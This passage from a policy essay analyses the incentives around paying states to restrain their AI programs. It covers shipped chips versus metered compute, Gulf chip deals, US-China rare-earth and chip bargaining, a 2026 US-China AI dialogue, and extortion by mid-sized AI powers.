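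Finke would also let members withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The notice period is meant to let members respond if an outsider starts catching up, since builders have completed a major AI data center in as little as four months. The right to withdraw would also give every member something to sell, as the right to leave the NPT did for North Korea in 1993. Finke assumes that members would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but North Korea had little reputation to protect. Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

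### Shipped chips and rented computing

A state that receives chips as a reward for restraining its AI program can use them to break its promise. By contrast, North Korea could not make plutonium from the fuel oil it received. With chips, it matters a great deal whether the state owns them or rents time on them.

Suppose a coalition rewards a state with the use of 10,000 H100s for five years. The chips cost about $310 million, or $62 million per year of use. Suppose also that breaking the agreement would be worth $100 million to the state.

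If the coalition ships the chips, the state can break the agreement after a year and still have four years of computing, worth about $250 million, so the reward gives it no reason to stay in the agreement. The chips could also perform 10²⁴ operations in just over two days, and 10²⁶ in less than eight months. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

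If the coalition keeps the chips in its own data centers and sells or gives the state metered access, a state that breaks the agreement after a year loses the remaining $250 million of access. The state has reason to comply for about three years and five months, until the remaining access falls below $100 million. Renewing the five-year term every year would keep the remaining access above that amount. The data center's owner can also see how much computing each customer uses and refuse a run that is too large, although a customer could split the work between several providers.

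| | Shipped chips | Chips with an operating license | Metered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state keeps if it breaks the agreement after a year | Chips worth about $250 million | Chips that should stop working | Nothing |
| How it could use the reward for banned training | Freely | By tampering with the chips | By hiding the purpose of its work |
| What the state risks | Little | A cutoff, or secret controls in the chips | A cutoff at any time |

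The last row shows why a government might reject the version that suits the payer best. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which plans around promised access could be left more vulnerable if the provider withdraws it, and that powerful states could use the access to force unrelated policy changes. A government that remembers what happened to Libya and Iran will ask for chips on its own soil.

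Chips that stop working unless an outside authority renews their operating license might be a compromise. Aarne and Petrie point out that a bloc that designed the licensing system could hide flaws in it to restrict its rival's chips. One of their remedies is to put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if the processors disagree. They think this might raise the security overhead from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. Rivals would still need to trust the casing that protects both processors.

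Renting a state access to a finished model seems safer than supplying chips, because it would help the state's AI program more slowly. It would still help, since the model can write code, assist with AI research and produce text for training other models.

### Chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the clearest cases of states trading commitments for AI hardware. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family, cut back its Chinese investments and removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and invest in data centers in the United States. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 the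 US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, subject to security and reporting rules.

These governments promised restraint toward China in return for help building AI faster, and nobody paid them to stop anything. Their bargaining power came from money, cheap energy and the possibility of buying from China instead. They also paid for the chips. At 2025 prices for older H100s, the full 500,000 would cost more than $15 billion a year. A payer would need to offer something very valuable to persuade them to give up the chips.

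The reported plan for the Emirates also reserved only about a fifth of the chips for G42. American companies would operate most of the rest in data centers there, which is closer to renting access. But the data centers are on Emirati soil, so the Emirates could withhold the chips in a dispute. The Saudi enrichment agreement raises the same problem.

### Chips and rare earths

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in motors, missiles and electronics. In April 2025, days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of them. Some foreign carmakers ran short of magnets and halted production. In June the two governments reached a truce, and the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. In July the United States also reversed its ban on selling China the H20, a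 weakened Nvidia AI chip. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said the sales were part of the deal over magnets.

That autumn the United States extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, on 9 October, China extended its rare-earth controls to more metals and to some goods made abroad. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and the two sides agreed to suspend those measures for a year. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure in American export rules.

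The April controls and the reward for them look like extortion, and the October round looks like a repeat demand, but retaliation explains the timing at least as well, because each Chinese step followed a new American restriction. Rare-earth licenses also give China the advantage that the Strait of Hormuz gave Iran. China can tighten or loosen them from week to week, and factories abroad notice at once.

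The United States was also giving ground on AI restraint in these deals. In exchange for metals, it loosened chip controls that were meant to slow China's AI development. If a government later offers China chips in return for a limit on training, the offer will be worth less because China has already obtained some access by other means. China may also no longer want the chips. In 2025 Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, partly to help its own chipmakers. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not moving, and that the two leaders' discussion of AI in May had ended with nothing signed.

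### The dialogue of autumn 2026

In September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, the U.S. and China held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes as their first AI dialogue. At the White House that month, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs (*Under human control*, The Business Times, 2026). They then agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz, 2026). Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

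ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The countries agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on AI or a reward for accepting one. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

An incident hotline costs little and rewards nobody, so it cannot encourage extortion. It might make a later deal safer, because a government that can ask about an alarming event is less likely to mistake an accident for a threat.

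### How far the objection applies

The critics' case is strongest for a medium-sized AI power that cannot win the race but can frighten those who might. Suppose such a state gathers 10,000 chips, trains a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and offers to keep the weights private for a price. It has spent a few hundred million dollars on hardware, and a satellite could not distinguish its facilities from an ordinary data center. Since nobody can confirm that it has no hidden copies, it can sell the same promise again next year. If it is paid in chips, it will have a better model to bargain with by then. Other states of similar size could afford to do the same.

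The reply is strongest for the United States and China, which matter most. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Neither country needs anyone else's money or models, so each would mainly offer the other its own halt. Exchanging halts gives neither rival chips or cash. Both countries are already expanding as fast as they can, so they have little room to expand further before talks to have more to trade away.

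Some AI threats are also hard to make believable, because the state would hurt itself by carrying them out. A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone would endanger its own citizens by building it. A government that does not believe this will build it anyway, and would want compensation for the lost benefits if it stopped. To extort money with this threat, a government would have to believe in the danger and convincingly pretend not to. Threats to hack other countries or release a model to criminals do not have this problem, because most of the harm would fall elsewhere.

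Governments can also sabotage a dangerous AI program, which limits what they will pay to halt it, as the option of air strikes did with Iran. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a world in which countries hold back one another's AI by threatening sabotage, and they ask whether sharing benefits could help turn that standoff into a verified agreement. A state with 10,000 chips in one building is easier to sabotage than China or the United States. But the smaller state can publish its model weights in less time than it takes to plan a raid, so an attack could cause the release it was meant to prevent.
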